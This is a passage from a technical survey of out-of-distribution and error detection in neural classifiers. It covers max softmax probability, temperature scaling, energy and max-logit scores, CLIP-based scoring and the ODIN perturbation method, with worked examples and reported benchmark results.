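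The mechanism is far from reliable. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image datasets and tested them against the other four. MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%, while a density model fitted to the last-layer activations reached 92.6%. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of a perfect score to overlap, where an OOD image produces the same activations as a familiar one, so no score computed from the last layer can separate the two. This figure probably overestimates the overlap, since the calculation assumes the density model is perfect and counts all of its errors as overlap.

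### Results on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images and other kinds of data. Their classifiers ranged from a simple model that averaged word vectors for film reviews to a 40-layer network for CIFAR images.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
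| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire, tagging parts of speech | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire, tagging parts of speech | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

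Every AUROC in the study was significantly better than guessing, though the margin was small for weblogs. MSP worked on the speech recogniser only after the "blank" symbol was left out of the softmax, because the recogniser outputs that symbol with high confidence at most moments, whatever the recording.

In the weak cases, the OOD inputs share many of the features the classifier relies on. Printed characters are made of strokes like those in digits, and the five held-out newsgroups contain the same kind of discussion as the other fifteen. Weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel marked as "atypically close to the training distribution", are closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The tagger also scores one word at a time, and most words in a weblog are used in ordinary ways.

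How much an input looks like the training data to a person is a poor guide to whether MSP will detect it. Gaussian noise looks no more like a digit than uniform noise does, but MSP detected uniform noise with an AUROC of 99% and Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 90%. Detection depends on whether the input happens to trigger the network's features.

Some of these tests would not count as OOD detection today. A noun in a weblog is still a noun, and a product review is still positive or negative, so the correct label is among the known classes. By the usual convention, these are covariate shifts, which a detector should not flag. The 61% on weblogs is therefore weaker evidence against the baseline than it seems, because the tagger's high confidence may have been justified for most of those words.

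Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID examples in one place as the correctly classified test examples and in another as all test examples. Leaving out misclassified examples makes OOD detection look easier, since they tend to have the lowest scores among ID examples.

### Detecting the classifier's own mistakes

The error-detection test compared correct and wrong answers within the ordinary test set. The AUROC fell as the error rate rose, from 97% on MNIST (1.7% error) to 93% on CIFAR-10 (5%) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (21%). On text it ranged from 82% for film reviews to 96% for tagging newswire.

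As with noise, the probabilities themselves were far too high. Mean confidence in a wrong answer was 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. The rarity of errors also complicates detection. The MNIST classifier misclassified about 169 of 10,000 digits, and the area under the precision-recall curve for finding these errors was 48%. That is far above the 1.7% of random guessing, but someone who checks the flagged digits will still find many that were classified correctly.

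Error detection has since become a standard use of MSP. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), for example, uses the softmax output as its baseline. In medicine, the predicted class is not always the most probable one. A screening programme might report disease whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.2, so it would classify a scan with a probability of 0.3 as diseased. The confidence in that prediction is 0.3, while the largest softmax probability is 0.7.

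### When better OOD detection makes error detection worse

Many later scores were meant to improve on MSP at OOD detection, and they often do so at the expense of error detection. One of them is the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Here are both scores for three pictures with invented logits:

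| Picture | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, labelled correctly | 10, 2, 0 | 0.9996 | 10.0 |
| Ambiguous dog, labelled "cat" | 10, 9.8, 0 | 0.55 | 10.6 |
| Apple, labelled "cat" | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4.1 |

The energy score separates the apple from both animals, so it is the better OOD detector, but it ranks the misclassified dog above the correctly classified cat. MSP gives the dog the lowest score of the three, which is right for error detection but means that the apple ranks above an in-distribution animal.

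In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD inputs. The energy score beat MSP at OOD detection, but it separated OOD pictures from correctly classified ones no better than MSP did. Its advantage came from scoring misclassified ID pictures more like correctly classified ones. That is no improvement for an operator who wants to reject misclassified pictures as well as OOD ones.

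There is a theoretical reason to expect the conflict. As Zhu and colleagues point out, Chow's rule is the best possible one for rejecting errors, while the density ratio is best for rejecting OOD inputs. The closer a score comes to the density ratio, the less it need have in common with the largest class probability. On their 110-layer networks, the AUROC for detecting errors was:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
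|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Largest logit | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Energy score | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Every row uses the same classifier, with the same mistakes, so the differences come only from the scores. ODIN does worst here, although Liang and colleagues designed it to detect OOD inputs better than MSP.

In the broadest test of this kind, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields on standard image sets, wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides. The tests covered ordinary images, blurred and noisy ones, unseen subtypes of the known classes, and new classes. No published method beat the softmax baseline across that range, whether the baseline was plain or averaged over 50 passes with some neurons randomly switched off. OOD methods performed best mainly when the new classes were very different from the training data.

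Their CIFAR-100 results show the trade-off, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve in thousandths, where lower is better. On ordinary test images, MSP scored 70 and the largest logit scored 88. When Tiny ImageNet was used as a source of new classes, MSP scored 321 and the largest logit scored 270. MSP is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects mostly ordinary images, but it may not be if many new classes are likely.

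They also found that rounding errors often affect MSP. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a prediction whose top class leads by 20 logits and one whose top class leads by 30 both get a probability of exactly 1, so MSP can't rank them. For a transformer network on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of the predictions. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for error detection from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some methods may have seemed to beat MSP only because of these rounding errors.

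The exact order of the methods in this test is less certain than the trade-off. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), some of them from the same group, found that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. With one mistake in ten predictions, moving the mistake from the highest confidence to the second highest lowers the area from 0.293 to 0.193, while moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers the area by only 0.011. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted mistakes by all predictions, not just the accepted ones, so that moving a mistake down one place always lowers the area by the same amount. This changed the top three methods on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most confident mistakes often turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled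 pictures.

### Keeping the softmax and adding what it lacks

Xia and Bouganis tried to keep MSP's ranking of errors while improving its detection of OOD inputs. They combined it with a second quantity $u$ from the last hidden layer, such as the total size of the activations, which is about the same for right and wrong answers but lower for OOD inputs:

$$C = -(1 - s)\left(1 + e^{-b(u-a)}\right).$$

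Here $s$ is the MSP, $a$ is three standard deviations below the ID average of $u$, and $b$ is one divided by the standard deviation. For an input with average $u$, the second bracket is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as with MSP alone. For an input six standard deviations below the average, the bracket is 21, which greatly magnifies any uncertainty in the MSP. With convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time, this combination matched or beat MSP on a wide range of OOD datasets.

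Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a classifier's answer only if the input passes separate thresholds on an OOD score and on MSP. They tested this on mixtures of ID and OOD images, counting both wrong answers and accepted OOD images as failures. MSP alone was hard to beat on ImageNet, with a risk-coverage area (lower is better) of 241 for near-OOD and 98 for far-OOD mixtures, against 322 and 192 for ODIN alone. Xia and Bouganis's combination did slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on ImageNet, where the network was a transformer.

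Using ODIN and MSP together lowered the area on CIFAR-100 from 368 to 330 for far-OOD mixtures, but only from 202 to 200 for near-OOD ones. These gains are optimistic because the calculation picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data. In a more realistic trial, Li and colleagues used MSP with ReAct, another OOD score, setting the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then testing on MNIST. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 26.0% with both scores and 24.4% with MSP alone. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9%, so most of the possible gain was lost by setting them on different OOD data.

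### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already built a detector that used more than the softmax. They attached a decoder, a second branch that tries to reconstruct the input, to the classifier and trained the two together on in-distribution examples. They then froze both and added an abnormality module, a few layers that receive, among other information, the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. They trained the module on clean examples labelled "normal" and distorted copies labelled "abnormal", so that its single output indicates how normal an input is.

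One test of the module used a speech network that identifies the sound in the middle of a short stretch of audio. Training used recordings distorted with artificial noise, either white noise or one of two kinds with more energy in the low frequencies. Testing used Chinese speech and recordings mixed with real noise from airports, cars, restaurants and other places. The average AUROC was 80% with maximum softmax probability and 97% with the module. It rose from 68% to 95% on restaurant noise and from 79% to 90% on Chinese speech.

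MSP did badly here because the noise hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. The classifier mislabelled 29.7% of the clean stretches and 30.4% of the distorted ones, so its probabilities barely changed. In an earlier experiment, similar noise more than doubled the errors of a different speech recogniser, and MSP detected it almost perfectly. MSP can detect unusual inputs only if they make the classifier less confident, and some do not. Flagging a noisy recording that the network still handles well is a false alarm if the aim is to catch wrong answers, but useful if the aim is to notice a broken microphone.

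On MNIST, training the module with blurred, rotated and noisy digits as the abnormal examples raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%. The result for Gaussian noise is unsurprising, since the training data included digits with Gaussian noise added, but the module also reached 100% on printed characters, which were not in that data.

The module needs abnormal training examples, because without them it could score perfectly in training by labelling every input "normal". The designer therefore has to guess which distortions will train it to generalize, much as the likelihood-ratio detectors depend on a guess about OOD data. In these tests, simple noise worked well enough. The decoder and extra layers also need training, whereas MSP can be computed from any classifier already in use.

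## Temperature scaling: from calibration to detection

Dividing every logit by the same positive number before the softmax changes a classifier's confidence but not its answers. That number is the temperature $T$, and the detection score becomes

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary MSP. With $N$ classes, higher temperatures push each probability towards $1/N$, and temperatures close to zero give nearly all the probability to the top class. Temperature does not change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used such a factor to test whether predicted probabilities vary too much.

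In 2017, Guo and colleagues fitted a mild temperature so that confidence would match accuracy. The same year, Liang and colleagues used the same formula for detection, setting $T$ to 1,000 in most of their ODIN experiments. A score at that temperature no longer measures confidence, but it can rank inputs better for detection.

### Fitting a temperature to correct confidence

Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimizes the average negative log probability of the correct label on labelled ID examples that the network did not train on. Suppose a two-class classifier always puts its chosen class 4 logits ahead, which gives a confidence of 98.2%, but is right on only 88% of these examples. The loss is 0.498 at $T=1$, 0.367 at $T=2$ and 0.433 at $T=4$. The minimum is at about $T=2$, where the confidence is 88%.

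The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so a very small calibration set can make an overconfident classifier even more overconfident.

Fitting a single temperature reduced the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues also tried a full linear transformation of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the held-out images and raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal.

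"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" argues that networks become overconfident because, once they classify almost all their training images correctly, they can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error still improved from 29% to 27% during this phase, while the probabilities got worse. A temperature above 1 reverses this overconfidence, at least for ID inputs.

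### What a temperature of 1,000 does to the ranking

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier puts the predicted class 15 logits ahead of each of the other nine. Its confidence is 99.9997% at $T=1$ and 10.1% at $T=1000$. Neither is a believable confidence for a classifier that is right about 95% of the time. At the high temperature, all scores lie just above $1/N$, so the operator has to set the threshold within that narrow band.

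To find out what still separates the inputs, write $\Delta_i = z_{\hat y} - z_i$ for the gap between the top logit and logit $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{\hat y}/T}$ gives

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_i e^{-\Delta_i/T}}.$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$. Adding them up gives the approximation of Liang and colleagues, here slightly rearranged:

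$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left[U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right]},\qquad U_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat y}\Delta_i,\qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq\hat y}\Delta_i^2.$$

$U_1$ is the mean gap and $U_2$ is the mean squared gap. The score rises with the expression in square brackets, whose second term shrinks as $T$ grows, so in the limit only $U_1$ affects the ranking. $U_1$ equals $N/(N-1)$ times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit. At very high temperatures, the score therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the mean.

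In a hypothetical example, a classifier with four classes processes two images. The first has logits (10, 8, 0, 0), so the gaps between the largest logit and the others are 2, 10 and 10, which gives $U_1 = 7.33$ and $U_2 = 68$. The second has logits (5, 1, 1, 1), so all three gaps are 4, which gives $U_1 = 4$ and $U_2 = 16$.

| Temperature | Score of (10, 8, 0, 0) | Score of (5, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
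| 1 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 100 | 0.2639 | 0.2576 |
| 1,000 | 0.25138 | 0.25075 |

At $T=1$ the second picture scores higher. A class that trails by 10 adds only $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, to the sum, so the first picture's score depends almost entirely on its strong runner-up. At $T=1000$ every gap counts roughly in proportion to its size, and the two gaps of 10 more than make up for the gap of 2. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.9. (The approximation in terms of $U_1$ and $U_2$ is useless that low, because the gaps are larger than $T$.)

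The example also shows why raising the temperature eventually stops helping. At $T=100$, the bracketed expression is 6.99 for the first picture and 3.92 for the second, within 5% of the limits of 7.33 and 4. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error converges to a constant as $T$ grows, and in their experiments the gains levelled off above about $T=100$. The proof does not show that this constant is lower than the error at $T=1$, because that depends on the logits of real images.

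### The pattern in real images

Liang and colleagues found that $U_1$ tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images in a DenseNet (a densely connected convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that among images with the same $U_1$, the ID images tend to have a larger $U_2$, meaning that their gaps are more uneven. A dog picture from CIFAR-10 had a high logit for dog, a fairly high one for cat, and much lower ones for car and truck. A Tiny ImageNet picture had one high logit, and the rest were close together. So the first invented picture above has the ID pattern, and the second has the OOD pattern.

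A known class usually resembles some of the other known classes, so its images also produce a high logit for a second class. Both MSP and the $U_2$ term at moderate temperatures penalize images for this. A high temperature removes the penalty.

On cropped LSUN photographs, the best setting for all three CIFAR-10 networks was $T=1000$ with no input perturbation, ODIN's other component, so these results isolate the effect of temperature. The size of the benefit depended on the network. FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, fell from 39.3% to 8.7% on the DenseNet, but only from 35.0% to 21.8% and from 34.6% to 23.0% on two wide residual networks. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN also reduced the DenseNet's FPR95 on four other sets of photographs, from 34–41% to 7–15%.

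The best temperature also depends on the OOD images. For each pairing of a network with an OOD set, the researchers tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000. Across 66 pairings on the CIFAR datasets, the best choice was 1,000 in 55 cases and 1 in the other 11. Eight of those 11 involved random noise. The other three involved CIFAR-20, a set of 20 classes that the researchers had removed from CIFAR-100 before training on the remaining 80. A red pepper from the removed classes and an apple from the known ones produced very similar logits, each with two other logits close to the largest. The pepper also resembles some known classes, so the pattern that makes a high temperature useful disappears.

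A high temperature also hides uncertainty between the top classes. Suppose one of 100 classes leads all the others by 10 logits. Raising one of the other logits to within 0.2 of the top one lowers MSP from 0.996 to 0.55, but lowers $U_1$ only from 10 to 9.90, because only one of the 99 gaps has changed. This probably explains much of why ODIN came last in Zhu and colleagues' error-detection tests.

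### Two classes, and how often the order changes

With two classes there is only one gap, $\Delta$, and the score is

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}},$$

which rises with $\Delta$ at every temperature. Gaps of 3 and 4 give scores of 0.953 and 0.982 at $T=1$, and 0.50075 and 0.50100 at $T=1000$. The second picture always ranks higher, so temperature alone cannot change the AUROC or FPR95 of a detector built on a classifier that only distinguishes, say, healthy from diseased tissue. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which tests how well reasoning models can judge when to withhold an answer, notes the same restriction for questions with two options.

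*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which two inputs swap ranks between $T=1$ and $T=3$, but suggests that temperature can affect the ranking of only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs. That may be true at the mild temperatures used for calibration. It cannot be true at ODIN's setting, because nearly a third of the cropped LSUN images moved from the accepted side of the DenseNet's threshold to the rejected side.

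*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls the dependence on scale "disturbing", because someone could make a softmax-based score look better or worse by multiplying all the logits by a constant. As the constant grows, which is the same as lowering $T$, the results approach a limit where the ranking depends only on the gap between the top two logits. In the high-temperature limit, the ranking depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others. There is no inherent reason to prefer any particular temperature between these limits.

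### The maximum logit and the energy score

Two later scores use the logits without normalizing them into probabilities. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used the largest logit, $\max_i z_i$. They argued that a classifier with a thousand classes often divides its probability among several that look alike, so an ordinary photograph can get a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on the scene dataset Places365. On CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap less, the gain was only 0.14 points. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that may assign several labels to one picture, for which a softmax makes little sense.

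In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score from the previous section, here with a temperature:

$$G(x;T) = T\log\sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax score and multiplying by $T$ gives

$$T\log S(x;T) = \max_i z_i - G(x;T).$$

At $T=1$, the logarithm of MSP is therefore the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

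Adding a third picture to the invented pair, with the first picture's logits lowered by 6, makes the differences visible:

| Logits | MSP | Mean gap $U_1$ | Maximum logit | Energy score, $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0, 0 | 0.881 | 7.33 | 10 | 10.13 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.948 | 4 | 5 | 5.05 |
| 4, 2, −6, −6 | 0.881 | 7.33 | 4 | 4.13 |

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits, so it is the same for the first and third pictures at any temperature. The maximum logit uses only the top class's logit. The energy score at $T=1$ is close to the maximum logit but rises slightly when other classes also have high logits.

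The third picture may be rare in real networks. In ordinary gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights sum to zero across the classes, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks the weights' initial sum. The mean logit should then be nearly the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the top logit minus the mean should give almost the same order as ranking them by the top logit.

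This would also explain why temperature helps one score and harms the other. Liu and colleagues tried raising $T$ from 1 to 1,000 in the energy score, as in ODIN, and found that ID and OOD inputs became harder to tell apart. For large $T$,

$$G(x;T) \approx T\log N + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_j,$$

so the energy score ends up ranking inputs by their mean logit, which carries little information. The softmax score subtracts that same mean from the top logit and keeps the useful part. Liu and colleagues settled on $T=1$, which leaves nothing to tune.

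With a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, MSP accepted an average of 51.0% of OOD images across six test sets (FPR95), compared with 35.7% for ODIN and 33.0% for the energy score. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 80.4%, 74.6% and 73.6%. However, the energy score had a lower AUROC than MSP for the CIFAR-10 network on two of the OOD sets, SVHN and a collection of textures.

The maximum logit score uses only the largest logit, while $U_1$ also includes all the others, weighted equally. The best choice may be somewhere between. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with a few of the next largest, choosing how many for each network. This lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit.

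### Temperature in image-text models

CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, turns images and texts into vectors, so it can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class $i$, and the model picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity $s_i$ to the image vector. This similarity lies between −1 and 1.

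In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) turned these similarities into a detection score, maximum concept matching:

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

They set $T=1$, which leaves the similarities unscaled. CLIP itself divides them by a learned temperature of 0.01, as *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) explains, so $T=1$ is 100 times CLIP's own temperature. Relative to the gaps between scores, it is comparable to a high setting in ODIN, because similarities differ by perhaps 0.1 where logits differ by 10. With 100 classes, the threshold was about 0.011, just above $1/N$.

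Ming and colleagues compared this score with the largest similarity alone, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID and nature photographs from iNaturalist as OOD. The softmax at $T=1$ lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points, and $T=10$ did about as well, as expected once raising $T$ further barely changes the ranking. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 42.7% with the softmax and 69.1% without. On easier tasks, such as recognising pet breeds, the largest similarity alone did as well or slightly better.

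They say that the softmax magnifies the difference between ID and OOD images, but at this temperature it hardly sharpens anything. The derivation above suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the score ranks images by their best similarity minus their average similarity. Suppose an ID image has a best similarity of 0.26 and an average of 0.16, and an OOD image has 0.27 and 0.21. The best similarity alone would rank the OOD image first, because that image is mildly similar to everything. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.10 for the ID image and 0.06 for the OOD image, so the ID image ranks first.

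Ming and colleagues also proved that the softmax score accepts no more OOD images than the largest similarity does if $T$ exceeds a certain bound. The theorem assumes that an OOD image's second-highest similarity is never far above the average of all its similarities except the highest. They estimated the bound at 0.65 for the ImageNet test, safely below 1, but the estimate is sensitive to rounding. It uses a threshold of 0.011, and a threshold of 0.0106, which rounds to the same value, would put the bound at 1.05. The measured improvement is better evidence than this estimate.

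How carefully users must set the temperature remains unclear. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) and *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) both treat it as a setting to tune for each dataset. The first also found that the largest similarity, which needs no temperature, works well after fine-tuning, especially when the known classes are finely divided. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) tested temperatures from 0.001 to 2 in a related score that also compares images with descriptions of OOD content, and found stable results within part of that range.

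### A different temperature for each input

A shared temperature can only reweight the gaps between logits. A temperature that varies by input can add new information, and it can change how inputs rank even with two classes. If two pictures with logit gaps of 3 and 4 get temperatures of 1 and 2, their softmax scores are 0.953 and 0.881, so the picture with the smaller gap ranks higher. How well the detector works then depends on the rule that sets the temperature.

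One such rule is Adaptive Temperature Scaling, which Krumpl and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Ray and Srivastava, it computes a temperature for each input from the activations of the network's intermediate layers, and other OOD detectors can build on it. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) also scale the logits by a separate factor for each input, without needing the training data.

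*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) scales the activations inside the network. Multiplying the last layer's inputs by a factor also multiplies the logits, apart from the bias term, so this resembles lowering the temperature. Regmi observed that a slight change to an image shifts the strongest activations more if the image is OOD. The method uses this shift to estimate how unfamiliar an input is, scales up activations more strongly for likely ID inputs, and then computes an energy score. On ImageNet, averaged over eight architectures, it reduced FPR95 by 14.94% for near-OOD sets and 21.67% for far-OOD sets compared with the best competing method.

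Other researchers adapt the temperature during training. For datasets in which some classes have few examples, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) varies the temperature by class and lowers it as training proceeds. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on extra OOD images. These equal probabilities, which correspond to an infinite temperature, discard the information that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat. *AOE* instead uses the network's own predictions as targets, softened by a finite temperature learned during training. Compared with outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 by 9.11% for far-OOD images but by only 0.64% for near-OOD ones. The learned temperature is used only during training, so the method cannot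 replace a post-hoc score when the operator cannot retrain the classifier.

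## Input perturbation and the complete ODIN detector

Besides raising the temperature, ODIN changes the image slightly and computes the score again. The change in score depends on the whole network, so it can carry information that the original logits lack.

### The algorithm

The detector of Liang and colleagues processes an image $x$ in five steps:

1. Run the image through the trained network and note the predicted class $\hat y$.
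2. Compute the gradient of $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the log of the softmax score would change if that value changed.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:
$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big).$$
4. Run the altered image through the network and compute its largest softmax probability, usually at $T=1000$.
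5. Accept the image as ID if this score exceeds the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

An accepted image keeps the label the network gave the original, so the perturbation does not affect the classifier's accuracy. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical perturbation size of $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the perturbed image in such a file would round the change away.

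MSP needs one forward pass, while ODIN needs two, plus a backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so ODIN takes roughly four times as long as MSP. ODIN also needs access to the network's internals. An operator who receives only a rented classifier's probabilities cannot compute the gradient directly, and estimating it by changing one input value at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes for a CIFAR image.

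Liang and colleagues adapted input perturbation from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A standard attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score of the true class. ODIN instead moves the pixels in the direction that raises the score of the predicted class, so it needs no label. If the prediction is correct and the temperature is the same, the two perturbations are exact opposites.

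Input perturbation also reinforces wrong predictions. If the classifier labels an apple as a frog, ODIN alters the image to make "frog" more probable. The method works only if this raises the probability less for the apple than it would for a real frog.

### How much the score rises

For a small change to the image, the change in any smooth function is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the derivative for that pixel. In ODIN, each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own derivative, so every product is positive. Adding them up gives

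$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\rVert_1,$$

where the 1-norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. If an image had only three pixels, with derivatives of 2, −1 and 0.5, a step of 0.1 would raise the log score by about 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. To this approximation, no other change of at most 0.1 per pixel would raise it more.

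At a high temperature the expression becomes simpler. Write $m(x) = z_{\hat y} - \bar z$ for the top logit minus the mean logit. When $T$ is large, $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ is approximately $-\log N + m(x)/T$, and combining this with the first-order gain gives

$$T\left[\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) + \log N\right] \approx m(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1.$$

The left side increases with the ODIN score, so ODIN ranks images roughly by the quantity on the right. The first term on the right is what a high temperature produces without any perturbation. The second measures how steeply the first changes with the pixel values.

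Suppose an ID image has $m = 9$ and a gradient norm of 2,000, while an OOD image has $m = 9.5$ and a norm of 1,000. Without perturbation, the OOD image ranks higher. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the perturbation adds 2.8 to $m$ for the ID image and 1.4 for the OOD image, giving 11.8 and 10.9, so the ID image ranks higher. Unlike a shared temperature, the perturbation can change the ranking even when there are only two classes.

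The temperature affects which images have room to gain. The gradient of the log score is

$$\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\neq\hat y} p_i\,\nabla_x\big(z_{\hat y}-z_i\big),$$

where the $p_i$ are the probabilities at temperature $T$. At $T=1$, an image with a confidence of 0.9999 leaves only 0.0001 of probability for all the other classes together, so its gradient is usually close to zero and its score hardly moves. At $T=1000$ every $p_i$ is close to $1/N$, and even the most confident image can gain. The factor $1/T$ shrinks the gradient but not the step, because the step uses only the signs.

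### Gradients of ID and OOD images

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that the gradient norm tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from most of the OOD sets. Among images with the same softmax score, the ID images also had the larger average norm, at both $T=1$ and $T=1000$. This second comparison matters more because a gradient norm that depended only on the score would add no information.

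The ODIN paper does not explain why in-distribution (ID) images should have steeper gradients. One plausible reason is that training makes the network sensitive to the features that distinguish the known classes. If frogs are a known class and apples are not, a picture of a frog contains many such features, which small pixel changes can strengthen all at once, while a picture of an apple contains fewer.

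The benefit disappears if $\varepsilon$ is too large. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the higher-order terms that the first-order formula omits. Their networks consist mostly of units that respond linearly until they switch on or off. A small step switches few of them, so the formula is nearly exact, but a larger step switches more, and the original gradient then predicts the result poorly.

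Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observed this breakdown in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they moved pixels a large step in the direction that should lower the MSP, it rose for many OOD images instead.

### Large gains on other datasets, small gains on similar classes

Liang and colleagues tested a 100-layer DenseNet and two wide residual networks, with 28 and 40 layers. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The DenseNet misclassified 4.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and 22.4% of CIFAR-100 ones. The OOD images came from a cropped and a resized version of both Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, from the scene photographs in iSUN, and from Gaussian and uniform noise.

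For each OOD set, the researchers held out 1,000 images for tuning. They tried every combination of ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. The detector was therefore tuned on the same kind of OOD images it was tested on, which an operator can rarely do.

The main results came from these datasets, and an appendix covered pairs of datasets whose classes are more alike. The table shows both sets of results for the DenseNet. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

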